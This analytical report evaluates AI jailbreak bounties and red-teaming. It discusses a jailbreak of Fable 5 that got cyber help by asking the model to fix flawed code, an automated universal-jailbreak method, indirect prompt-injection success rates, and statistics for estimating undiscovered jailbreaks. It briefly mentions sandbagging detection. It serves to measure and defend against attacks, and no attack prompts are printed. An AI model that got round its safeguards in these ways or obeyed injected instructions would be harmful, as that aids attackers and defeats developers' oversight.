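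But the comparison with weaker models doesn't show what the same jailbreak could do with more difficult code. If the flaws in Amazon's sample were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, whether or not the jailbreak let Fable 5 find much harder ones. Testing this would require repeating the jailbreak on code whose flaws Mythos 5 can find but Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic's post doesn't report such a test. That test is the relevant one for the government's concern, which an official told Axios was about models at the level of Mythos and above.

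Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding or exploiting flaws, and that defenders were losing a useful tool. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought of the policy, but it cannot confirm Moussouris's account of the finding because, as she acknowledged, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

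### The repair and the return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company said that in the remaining cases the model might give information not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic admitted that its fix, a new classifier, would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. In Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the model completed 54.8% of the tasks in a software engineering test on the first attempt, down about ten points from June. Its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%, had shrunk by roughly half. Moussouris welcomed the model's return but objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the stricter safeguards would slow down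 defensive work.

The new classifier probably does little to hinder an attacker targeting code as simple as Amazon's. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. The classifier helps more if the technique would also have worked on harder targets, a possibility Anthropic played down.

Anthropic has since relaxed its position on this kind of work. According to the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic will let users look for vulnerabilities in source code with the model, as it already did with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has also tried to widen access for legitimate biology research, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains.

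Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so if Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led it to intervene. But Anthropic's post doesn't include CAISI's methods or results, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes the claim to Anthropic.

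When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in the model, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Three days later, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported a security researcher's claim to have jailbroken the model again, but described the claim as an online rumour.

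### Was the bounty's statement true?

Nothing in the public record disproves Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic could still make that claim on 30 June. Pliny's claim covers the widest range of subjects, but the screenshots do not show that one technique could unblock most cyberattack tasks. Amazon's finding was much narrower. But the public had Fable 5 for only about three days before the suspension, so the absence of a universal jailbreak by the end of June is also weak evidence.

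The statement was true but narrow. People who treat an unclaimed reward as evidence of safety can fairly say that the bounty was about the cost of a broad attack, which seems to have been high. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an existing jailbreak to the final safeguards, and the result worked on only one of the harder tasks. If one person worked eight hours a day at $100 an hour, the adaptation alone would cost $4,000. A casual user would not pay that much, but a criminal gang might if it expected to make more from the attack.

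The sceptics have the stronger argument about Fable 5 itself. The private competition would probably have ended without a jailbreak even if the model had been no harder to break than the modified Opus 4.8, and the AI Security Institute made progress where the bounty's participants had not. Amazon's finding doesn't support the sceptics in the same way. The bounty paid for completed offensive tasks, and a request to repair flawed code would probably not have qualified, so the finding is not evidence of how well the programme could detect a universal jailbreak.

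If bounties are judged as a way to find and fix flaws, the most useful report of the month came from outside the programme. Amazon's researchers gave Anthropic a specific behaviour to block, and Anthropic had a new classifier within three weeks. The HackerOne programme gives other researchers a regular way to send in such reports. The bounty was only one part of Anthropic's argument for the release. The company also relied on monitoring and had started keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

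That argument had a gap, however. Anthropic had promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, but it had no agreement with the government about which lesser jailbreaks would justify withdrawing the model. When a lesser jailbreak appeared, officials wanted to know whether it was dangerous. The bounty result was largely irrelevant to that question because it was a count of hours without a universal jailbreak.

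### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic and officials disagreed mainly about how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic compared the help Fable 5 had given with what people could already get from other models, and found no difference. Officials thought the jailbreak had given access to part of a model they considered a threat to national security. According to its post, Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and every jailbreak reported so far fell within that margin. On this view, Amazon had bypassed the classifiers without obtaining the kind of help they were meant to prevent.

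The margin makes null results harder to interpret. When a developer blocks more harmless requests, outsiders have more ways to get an answer that was meant to be blocked, and some will call this a jailbreak. A bounty that pays only for serious harm will not count those cases, so the public can hear in the same week that the safeguards held for 1,000 hours and that someone broke them in days, and both can be accurate. Anthropic later divided cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, so readers can at least see which boundary a jailbreak has crossed.

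The effort behind the finding received less attention than it deserved. Anthropic quoted hours of testing, but neither the company nor the government said how long Amazon's researchers had worked. We know only that they finished within about two days of the release. Such a simple technique would be easy for others to rediscover, which made it more urgent to an official who thought it dangerous, but Anthropic took its simplicity as a sign that the finding was minor.

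How much weight each side gave the other's account depended on trust. Anthropic selected the outside expert who read Amazon's report, ran the comparison with weaker models and relayed CAISI's opinion. The government's order did not explain the threat, and its officials spoke to reporters anonymously. Kahn notes an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have made matters worse, because an official regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her description of the report could still be accurate, but it could not reassure officials who distrusted her.

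## Whether paid testers search as hard as real attackers

The public part of the Fable 5 bounty involved roughly 1,000 hours of testing, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing, because a specialist may find in an afternoon what many beginners would miss in a year. A programme's chance of finding a flaw also depends on what the testers try and when they give up. Researchers have little direct evidence on this for jailbreak bounties, so this section starts with ordinary software, where they have studied bounty records for more than a decade.

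### What software bounties show

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid 501 rewards, totalling about $580,000, for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid 190, totalling about $570,000, for flaws in Firefox. Both programmes looked like good value compared with hiring full-time researchers, but bounty hunters reported only 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over that period, and 24% of those in Firefox's.

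Those percentages do not measure how likely bounty hunters are to find a given flaw, because they might have found many of the other flaws if someone else had not found them first, and nobody knows how many flaws everyone missed. Still, a busy bounty at a rich company left most of the known flaws for other people to find.

Longer effort by the same testers is a poor substitute for new ones. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that

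number of flaws found ∝ (number of researchers)^1.1

On that pattern, twice as many researchers in a programme find about 2.1 times as many flaws. A researcher's later finds in a programme paid more, but the chance of making another fell faster than the reward rose, so researchers had a financial incentive to move to a newer programme. Discoveries in a typical programme also slowed. On the fitted curve, researchers found about a third as many flaws in the sixteenth week as in the first.

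This does not prove that recruiting more people works, because a programme full of easy flaws may attract more researchers. The data also come from paid rewards, so they seem to leave out people who searched and found nothing. But it is plausible that recruiting helps, since newcomers may see what others have missed. If the same is true of jailbreaks, 100 new testers working ten hours each would find more than existing testers would in another 1,000 hours.

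Higher pay may not attract those new people. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used HackerOne's records of more than 50,000 valid reports from 2014 to 2020 to estimate a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that doubling the reward would produce only about 7% to 15% more valid reports. Sridhar and Ng thought the true response was probably stronger, because they could not account for the severity of the flaws. HackerOne's programme managers also suggested that beginners cared least about the reward and the best hackers cared more.

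In July 2024, Google raised its top bug bounty reward from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined the next six months. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports of flaws in the most important systems rose by three a month. There was no significant increase in two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive, and veterans contributed more of the high-value finds.

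The two studies are compatible if money mainly affects what skilled people work on. That would be encouraging for jailbreak bounties, where one very difficult find matters more than many minor reports. It also fits the earlier payoff calculation, in which a modest reward bought only a few hours of a professional's time. But something besides the reward may have contributed to Google's increase.

A bounty on an unreleased model also misses people who come across flaws while using a product for something else, because nobody outside the company is using the model that way yet. Wang and colleagues think most participants in Google's programmes are such people rather than professionals. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, found that 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable releases of Chromium, the open-source project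 behind Chrome, but only 198 reported flaws in development releases. The gap was smaller in Firefox, at 413 to 285.

Atefi and colleagues also compared the flaws outsiders reported with 55 that attackers had exploited. In Chromium, 71% of the exploited flaws were rated "high" severity, against 45% of those outsiders reported. Attackers probably choose the most damaging flaws they find, and 55 is a small sample. Still, the difference suggests that bounty hunters may spend much of their time on flaws that attackers would ignore.

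### How long experts take to break AI safeguards

The best measurements for AI come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff are paid to attack developers' safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

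The time needed to break a system had risen sharply, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. People who adapt their attacks to a system have generally been able to defeat defences that would pass a test against a fixed list of known jailbreaks.

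Xander Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreaking team, calls these times "a pretty rough metric". In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), he said his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biology but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours could overstate or understate how much the defenses improved. The ten minutes excludes the time someone else spent inventing the public jailbreak, which makes the first system look weaker than it was. But Davies said that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve. If the attackers had become more skilled between the two tests, the second system was stronger than the comparison suggests.

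A bounty's chance of finding a universal jailbreak can depend more on attracting one very good tester than on the total hours searched. As a rough illustration, an expert who finds one every seven hours on average would have about a 98% chance of finding one in 26 hours, the average time an active tester spent in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. If 183 people each searched for 26 hours but were a thousand times slower, together they would have only about an even chance. The seven-hour figure comes from one attack on one unnamed system, so it cannot be used to estimate how Anthropic's testers should have done.

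More recent results are mixed. The institute tested Claude Fable 5 briefly in June 2026 and made only partial progress towards a universal jailbreak before the model's release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

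### Which side has the advantage

Once a model is public, more people can attack it, and they have more time. Anthropic's week-long contest drew about 76 times as many people as were active in its 2024 bounty. Many bounties close on a fixed date, but an attacker can try again whenever someone invents a new technique. Attackers can also copy one another, as the institute did when it broke a system in ten minutes. They can use methods that a bounty does not allow, such as the large-scale automation unavailable to participants in the Fable 5 programme.

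Bounty testers have other advantages over real attackers. Anthropic's 2024 testers had inside information and feedback that a criminal would lack. Testers can also send one suspicious request after another, while an ordinary customer who did this might lose their account. Many testers have also jailbroken models before, and AISI expected a novice to take far longer than its own expert had.

A bounty can overstate or understate the danger, depending on the attacker. If experienced testers fail for a month, that is reassuring about a lone novice, who has less skill and gets less help. It is much less reassuring about a well-funded group, or about thousands of hobbyists who post their successes online for novices to copy.

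### Who stays away

Vetting makes the pool of testers smaller. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones, but also about ten times as many invalid reports. A company testing for biological misuse has another reason to vet testers, because its test questions may be sensitive. *Given Enough Eyeballs* recommends recruiting new participants, which a company can do while vetting them.

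Confidentiality probably puts off people who work for recognition. Sridhar and Ng report that hackers become much more active in a programme after the company starts publishing the flaws they find. Testers also have to trust the company's judgement, since Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" which jailbreaks reveal enough harmful information to earn a reward.

A formal programme can get reports from some people who would otherwise keep quiet. In a survey of 1,698 top HackerOne researchers, nearly a quarter had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. A bounty with written permission to attack should remove much of that fear. One aim of Anthropic's standing programme is to give people a legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

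Politics can also keep people out. Some programmes restrict where participants live, and Sridhar and Ng mention a Pentagon bounty open only to researchers based in the United States. Other people may refuse to help a company they distrust, or object to restrictions on what a model can say. It is hard to know how many capable testers stay away for these reasons. But someone who would rather publish jailbreaks than sell them is unlikely to join a confidential bounty and quite likely to attack the model after release.

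### What automation does to a tester-hour

Tester-hours have always been an imperfect measure of how much searching was done, and automated attacks make them a much worse one, but developers report them as if every hour involved about the same amount of searching. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack, announced in February 2026, that produced universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers. The week-long public contest against those classifiers had produced only one undisputed universal jailbreak. The attack also worked against the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT‑5.

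An automated run against Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 and used 660,000 queries. At the pace of the public Fable 5 competition, people would need 6,600 hours to make as many attempts, costing $132,000 at $20 an hour. An attempt by a person usually yields more information than an automated one, so the two efforts aren't equivalent. But counting only human hours would leave out nearly all of the automated effort.

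The $330 also excludes most of what the first attacker would have to spend. AISI needed months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Three weeks of full-time work at $100 an hour would cost $12,000. The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans. If a company closed each account after 1,000 such queries, an attacker would need 660 accounts for one run. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures.

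AI systems can also do the testing themselves, and they are improving quickly. In December 2025, AISI reported that leading models still struggled with its cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack. A year later, Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT‑6 and GPT‑6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Breaking into a network is a different skill from jailbreaking a model, but a tester with such an assistant can probably try far more in an hour than someone could in 2024.

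Hours alone are a poor measure of how hard an automated tester searched, because the search also depends on the computing budget. In 2026 AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power changed both their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A search that fails with a small budget might succeed with a larger one. A developer should report the number of queries, the money spent on computing and the models used, as well as the human hours.

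Automation helps with measurement because a program won't stop early when a prize seems unlikely, and a developer can run the same attack on each new system and compare the results. But a thousand copies of one model will tend to try similar things, so they are a poor replacement for a thousand people with different ideas.

When searching is easy, reviewers can also receive more reports than they can handle. Wang and colleagues note that low-quality reports written with AI greatly increased reviewers' workload in 2025, sometimes to a critical degree. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* expects software bounties to respond by paying for well-documented findings rather than suspicions. If a jailbreak bounty doesn't adapt, its reviewers could overlook a real jailbreak among hundreds of false reports, and the programme's detection power would fall even as the number of attempts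 rose.

### How to measure detection power

A developer can estimate how good its testers are by planting known weaknesses in the system and counting how many they find, a method called error seeding. AI researchers already do something similar in auditing games, in which one team hides a problem in a model and another looks for it. In 2025 AISI used such a game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

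Suppose a developer plants 20 weaknesses in the copy that testers will attack, without telling them how many there are. The testers find 12, so the estimated chance of finding any one planted flaw is

12 ÷ 20 = 60%

With only 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 39% to 78%. Suppose the testers also report six flaws that nobody planted. If these natural flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, the estimated total is

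6 ÷ 0.6 = 10

and four are still undiscovered. If the testers had instead found no natural flaws, the developer could use 60% as the detection power in the earlier formula. Starting from even odds, the chance that a serious flaw remained would be 29%.

The method's main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because someone at the company has to think of them and testers may think of the same things. The table compares the estimates above with what they would be if testers were only a third as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one.

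| | Natural flaws equally easy to find | Natural flaws a third as likely to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a given natural flaw | 60% | 20% |
| Natural flaws in total, if testers found six | 10 | 30 |
| Natural flaws still undiscovered | 4 | 24 |
| Chance that a flaw remains after a null result, from even odds | 29% | 44% |

A developer could make the test more realistic by leaving in some jailbreaks that earlier testers took a long time to find. But people have already found those, and the flaws that matter most may be ones nobody has found. The developer also has to pay for planted flaws as if they were real, or testers will feel cheated. It must then remove them before release, so the public gets a slightly different system from the one tested.

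Showing that testers catch nearly all flaws of a given kind requires planting many of them. By the rule of three, testers would have to find all of about 30 planted flaws to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such flaws, and all of about 300 to show that they catch at least 99%. These numbers assume that each flaw is an independent test. A team that misses one flaw is likely to miss others like it, so more may be needed.

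A developer can avoid planting anything by hiring two teams that work independently and comparing their finds. Suppose team A finds eight jailbreaks and team B finds six, with four in common. Team A found four of team B's six, so its estimated chance of finding any one jailbreak is 67%. The estimated total is

8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The teams have found ten different jailbreaks between them, which leaves about two undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy jailbreaks, and too high if they specialise in different kinds. Specialisation is plausible, since Atefi and colleagues found that browser companies' own staff and outside bounty hunters reported significantly different types of flaw. It may also be hard to decide whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. If neither team finds anything, there is no overlap to measure, although the developer could still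 compare the teams' narrow jailbreaks.

Developers can also check old null results against what people found later. Suppose a company has run 20 bounties, of which ten found a universal jailbreak and ten did not. Outsiders later find one in three of the ten systems that had seemed sound. At least 13 systems were then flawed, and the bounties caught ten of them, so their detection power was at most

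10 ÷ 13 = 77%

The true figure could be lower, because some of the other seven systems may have flaws that nobody has found or made public.

The public record is too short to calculate a miss rate for real bounties. Testers in Anthropic's bounty on its two-stage classifiers missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found. Fable 5 has a better record so far because it also held in FAR.AI's test, though the classifier Anthropic added after the suspension may have helped. Even with a longer record, if attackers broke a system a year later with a technique that nobody knew during the bounty, counting that as a miss would understate the testers' skill.

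## What the number and severity of reported jailbreaks measure

Testers usually find something even when nobody claims the top reward. Anthropic's 2024 bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but the company received 85 reports to analyse. A total like that depends on how hard people looked and what the company agreed to count, as well as on how weak the safeguards are, so a smaller total on the next system may not mean its safeguards are better.

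### Why a raw count misleads

As a rough model,

valid reports = testers × hours each × finds per hour × share that graders accept

Only the number of valid reports per hour of testing is much use as a measure of the safeguards, and it also depends on the testers' skill. Suppose testers file 20 valid reports on one system in 500 hours and 40 on its successor in 4,000 hours. The successor has twice as many reports, but each took an average of 100 hours of testing instead of 25.

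A developer can change the number of reported jailbreaks without changing the model, for example by raising rewards. After Google raised its top software reward in 2024, exceptional reports roughly tripled within six months. Publicity can also increase the number of reports by attracting more participants. Grading affects the results too, since the best reports in Anthropic's 2024 bounty passed fewer questions under a stricter standard.

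The count can also fall while the system stays the same, because testers get bored, run out of ideas or move to a newer programme. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. Setting up an attack on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company's community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but Fredrikson thinks it would have if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people interested.

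More reports can mean that the system is less safe or that testers searched it more thoroughly. Publishing how many hours testers spent and how many queries they sent helps to separate these explanations, as does recording how often different testers report the same flaw.

### What duplicate reports reveal

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they trap. If nearly every new animal belongs to a species they have already caught, they have probably found most of the species. Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applies their methods to software, treating each test as a trapped animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The same methods work for a bounty if graders record which flaw each report describes.

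Suppose a bounty receives 40 valid reports that describe 25 distinct flaws. Testers reported 18 of these flaws once and four of them twice, and the other three account for the remaining 14 reports. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw:

flaws reported once ÷ number of reports = 18 ÷ 40 = 45%

Of the 40 reports, 18 describe a flaw that only one person reported. Any of these 18 would have described a flaw new to the developer even if it had arrived last, while any of the other 22 would have described a flaw the developer already knew about. The next report should therefore have about an 18 in 40 chance of describing a new flaw.

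Another formula, Chao1, estimates how many flaws there are altogether. It is named after the statistician Anne Chao:

total ≈ distinct flaws + (flaws reported once)² ÷ (2 × flaws reported twice)

total ≈ 25 + 18² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 65

So testers have probably missed about 40 flaws. The formula comes from a simple case. Suppose there are N flaws, all equally easy to find, and each attracts λ reports on average. If the reports are independent, the expected numbers of flaws with no reports, one report and two reports are

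N e^(−λ), N λ e^(−λ) and N λ² e^(−λ) ÷ 2

Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives N e^(−λ), which is the number of flaws nobody has reported.

The formula tends to give too low a total when some flaws are easier to find than others, as real flaws are. In the example, three flaws attracted more than a third of the reports, so 65 is better read as a minimum. Böhme says software has a large number of very rare "species", and if jailbreaks are like that, the true total could be much higher.

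If the developer fixes all 25 known flaws, it can truthfully announce that it has fixed every reported jailbreak, although it has fixed only about 38% of the estimated total. That percentage somewhat understates the effect of the repairs, because the known flaws include the ones that people find most often. Before the repairs, about 55% of new reports would have described one of these 25.

Duplicates help to show whether a high count comes from a system with many flaws or a thorough search. If 40 reports describe only eight flaws, testers keep finding the same ones and may have found most of those they can. If they describe 38, testers probably have many more to find.

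Duplicates can also make a null result more informative. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme points out that when a series of tests has exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one. The estimate covers the chance of discovering anything new, which includes a first error.

Suppose the 40 reports in the example are all narrow jailbreaks. The chance that the next report is a universal jailbreak is then at most about 45%, a limit too high to be reassuring. If testers had reported all but one of the flaws more than once, the limit would be 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. A finding of no universal jailbreaks is therefore more convincing once testers have begun to report the same narrow jailbreaks repeatedly.

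These estimates describe the next report but don't predict when it will arrive. They also assume that people keep searching in the same way. Böhme warns that automated testing tools that learn from their own results can produce sudden surges of discoveries. Human testers also learn, and one success may show them where to find several more.

### What is lost by paying only the first finder

The calculations need different testers to report the same jailbreak. Some bounties discourage this by paying the full reward only to the first finder, as OpenAI's did in 2025, so a tester who hears that someone else has won has little reason to report the same jailbreak.

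If the company in the example received only the first report of each flaw, it would have 25 reports of 25 flaws. The Good–Turing estimate would be 25 ÷ 25, or 100%, and Chao1 would require dividing by zero. The company would have the same data whether testers had found each flaw ten times or had found only 25 of thousands of flaws.

A developer could pay a smaller amount for independent duplicates. At $500 each, the 15 duplicates in the example would cost $7,500. But a tester might pass a find to friends, who would submit it again for the money. These extra duplicates would also distort the estimate by suggesting that few flaws remained. Non-disclosure agreements help, since testers who keep their finds secret are more likely to reach the same flaw independently.

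### When two jailbreaks are the same

Even if every report is recorded, someone has to decide which ones describe the same flaw. In ordinary software, two reports usually describe the same flaw if one code change fixes both. That test works badly for jailbreaks because retraining a classifier may stop two attacks that have little in common. Prompts with different wording may also exploit the same weakness.

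A few of these decisions can change the estimates a great deal. The table shows the same 40 reports under three gradings.

| Grading | Distinct flaws | Reported once | Reported twice | Chance next report is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 18 | 4 | 45% | 65 |
| Graders match six of the one-off reports into three pairs | 22 | 12 | 7 | 30% | 32 |
| Graders decide two of the pairs were different flaws | 27 | 22 | 2 | 55% | 148 |

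Three decisions to merge reports halve the estimated total, and two decisions to split them more than double it. The Good–Turing figure changes much less, so it is safer to publish. A developer that publishes either figure should explain how it decided which reports described the same jailbreak, preferably using a rule it wrote before the reports came in.

Software can apply such a rule consistently. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) sorted the successful attacks from a large public competition this way. The researchers turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks with different goals if their lists were very similar (a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 is the maximum). Many attacks were copies of a shared template. One template worked on 58% of the tested behaviours for one Google model and on 33% for two models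 from other companies.

Someone could count that template as one jailbreak or as dozens. The number of groups also depends on the chosen cut-off of 0.9, and two attacks with similar wording may exploit different weaknesses.

### Competitions that compare models

Comparing success rates instead of counting flaws can avoid some of these problems. For this comparison, the same people should attack several models under the same rules, and the organisers should record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

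The competition that Zou and colleagues analysed ran on Gray Swan's Arena platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, including several not yet released. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and participants tried to make them break a stated policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. AI systems judged the attempts first, and experts from the institute could rule on appeals.

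More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Claude models had the lowest success rates, which is good evidence that they were harder to break than the others in these scenarios. Participants could not see the models' names, so they could not favor or target a particular company. A bounty on a single model can't provide this kind of comparison.

The size of the rates is harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts, and got an overall rate of 12.7%. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. The rate also depends on the mix of attacks. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. These attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat, so a model that faced more indirect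 attacks would look worse.

Timing and prizes also affected the results. OpenAI's o3 was added late in the competition, and Zou and colleagues note that this may have inflated its success rate, presumably because participants had already practised. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded speed, first breaks and the total number of successful breaks. Rewarding the total encourages people to repeat an attack that works, while rewarding first breaks encourages them to target a model no one has broken yet, so the success rates partly reflect where participants expected to earn the most.

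The bigger limitation is that a ranking only puts the models in order. Participants managed to break every one of the 22 models on every type of behaviour they were asked to produce, so even the best model was not secure. A difference between models can also disappear when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on one model and 10% of the time on another, and that attempts are independent:

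| Attempts | Model with a 2% rate | Model with a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 87% | more than 99.9% |

The first model is five times as hard to break in one attempt, but someone who can make 100 attempts will probably break both. Zou and colleagues saw this when they ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. One attempt succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models.

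The Arena relaunched in October 2026 with a competition on indirect prompt injection. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan scheduled new scenarios every week until 2 November. Fredrikson recalled that participants in the first contest, in 2024, often broke Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled people could usually break them within about a day. He thinks developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

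He may well be right, but success rates from 2025 and 2026 are not enough to show it, because the tasks and participants have changed. The organisers could solve this by including an old model in each new contest. If participants broke the old model as easily as before but had more trouble with the new models, the new models would have improved.

Another way to compare models is to run the same set of attacks against each. The *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, measures a "Resilience Gap", the difference between how often a model gives acceptable answers normally and how often it does so under attack. If a model's rate falls from 95% to 80%, the gap is 15 percentage points. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap but gives acceptable answers less often in both conditions, so readers need both rates.

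Testing with a fixed set of attacks also makes new models look safer than they are. Zou and colleagues found that attacks worked best on the models they were designed for. This bias may explain part of the drop Hall reported in the number of old jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, though some of the drop is probably real improvement.

### A scale for severity

Counts and success rates don't distinguish a jailbreak that produces working ransomware from one that produces advice found in textbooks. After the dispute in June 2026 over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July. It hoped companies and governments could use the scale to describe the same jailbreak in the same terms. Graders use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

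| Axis | What it measures | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing that attackers could not already do |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs time and skill with language models |
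| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

Graders add the four scores and convert the total into one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders assign CJS-0 to any jailbreak with no capability gain, however broad or easy it is.

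Graders can raise the final rating above the calculated band but cannot lower it. They may raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no quick repair is possible, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. This lets them correct for cases where adding scores understates the danger. For example, a jailbreak that revealed an unknown critical flaw in software used everywhere might score highly on capability gain but almost nothing on the other axes, so its total would be too low.

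Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have provided a large capability gain and received a serious rating. A jailbreak that gets essentially the same output from a model today is rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

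By this reasoning, the Amazon finding that led to the dispute would probably be CJS-0, since Anthropic reported that much weaker models could produce the same output. CNAS, a Washington think tank, took the finding more seriously. Its report *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) described the jailbreak as apparently giving researchers "information useful for conducting cyberattacks". Both descriptions can be true, because information that is useful to an attacker can also be available elsewhere.

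However, the CJS-0 rating would cover only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, not what their technique might do with harder code. Scoring breadth properly also requires someone to try the technique on many tasks.

A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, as a bounty's non-disclosure agreement requires, but gets the full score if a stranger posts it online. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a technique can receive a lower rating because a bounty tester found it. A developer that compares jailbreaks from its bounty with jailbreaks from the internet should leave out discoverability.

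### Objections to the scale

One objection is that the developer grades its own product. The floor stops it from lowering the final rating, but the developer also chooses the four scores that determine the floor. A company that wanted a low rating could give a low score for capability gain.

Anthropic can reply that written criteria, which were missing from the June dispute, make such a choice easier to challenge. A critic can point to one axis of the scale and argue that its score should be three instead of one. Anthropic is also developing the scale with other companies, so it will not decide alone what the scores mean. But a critic needs to see the four scores and the evidence for them, so the scale is a much less useful check if a company publishes only the final band.

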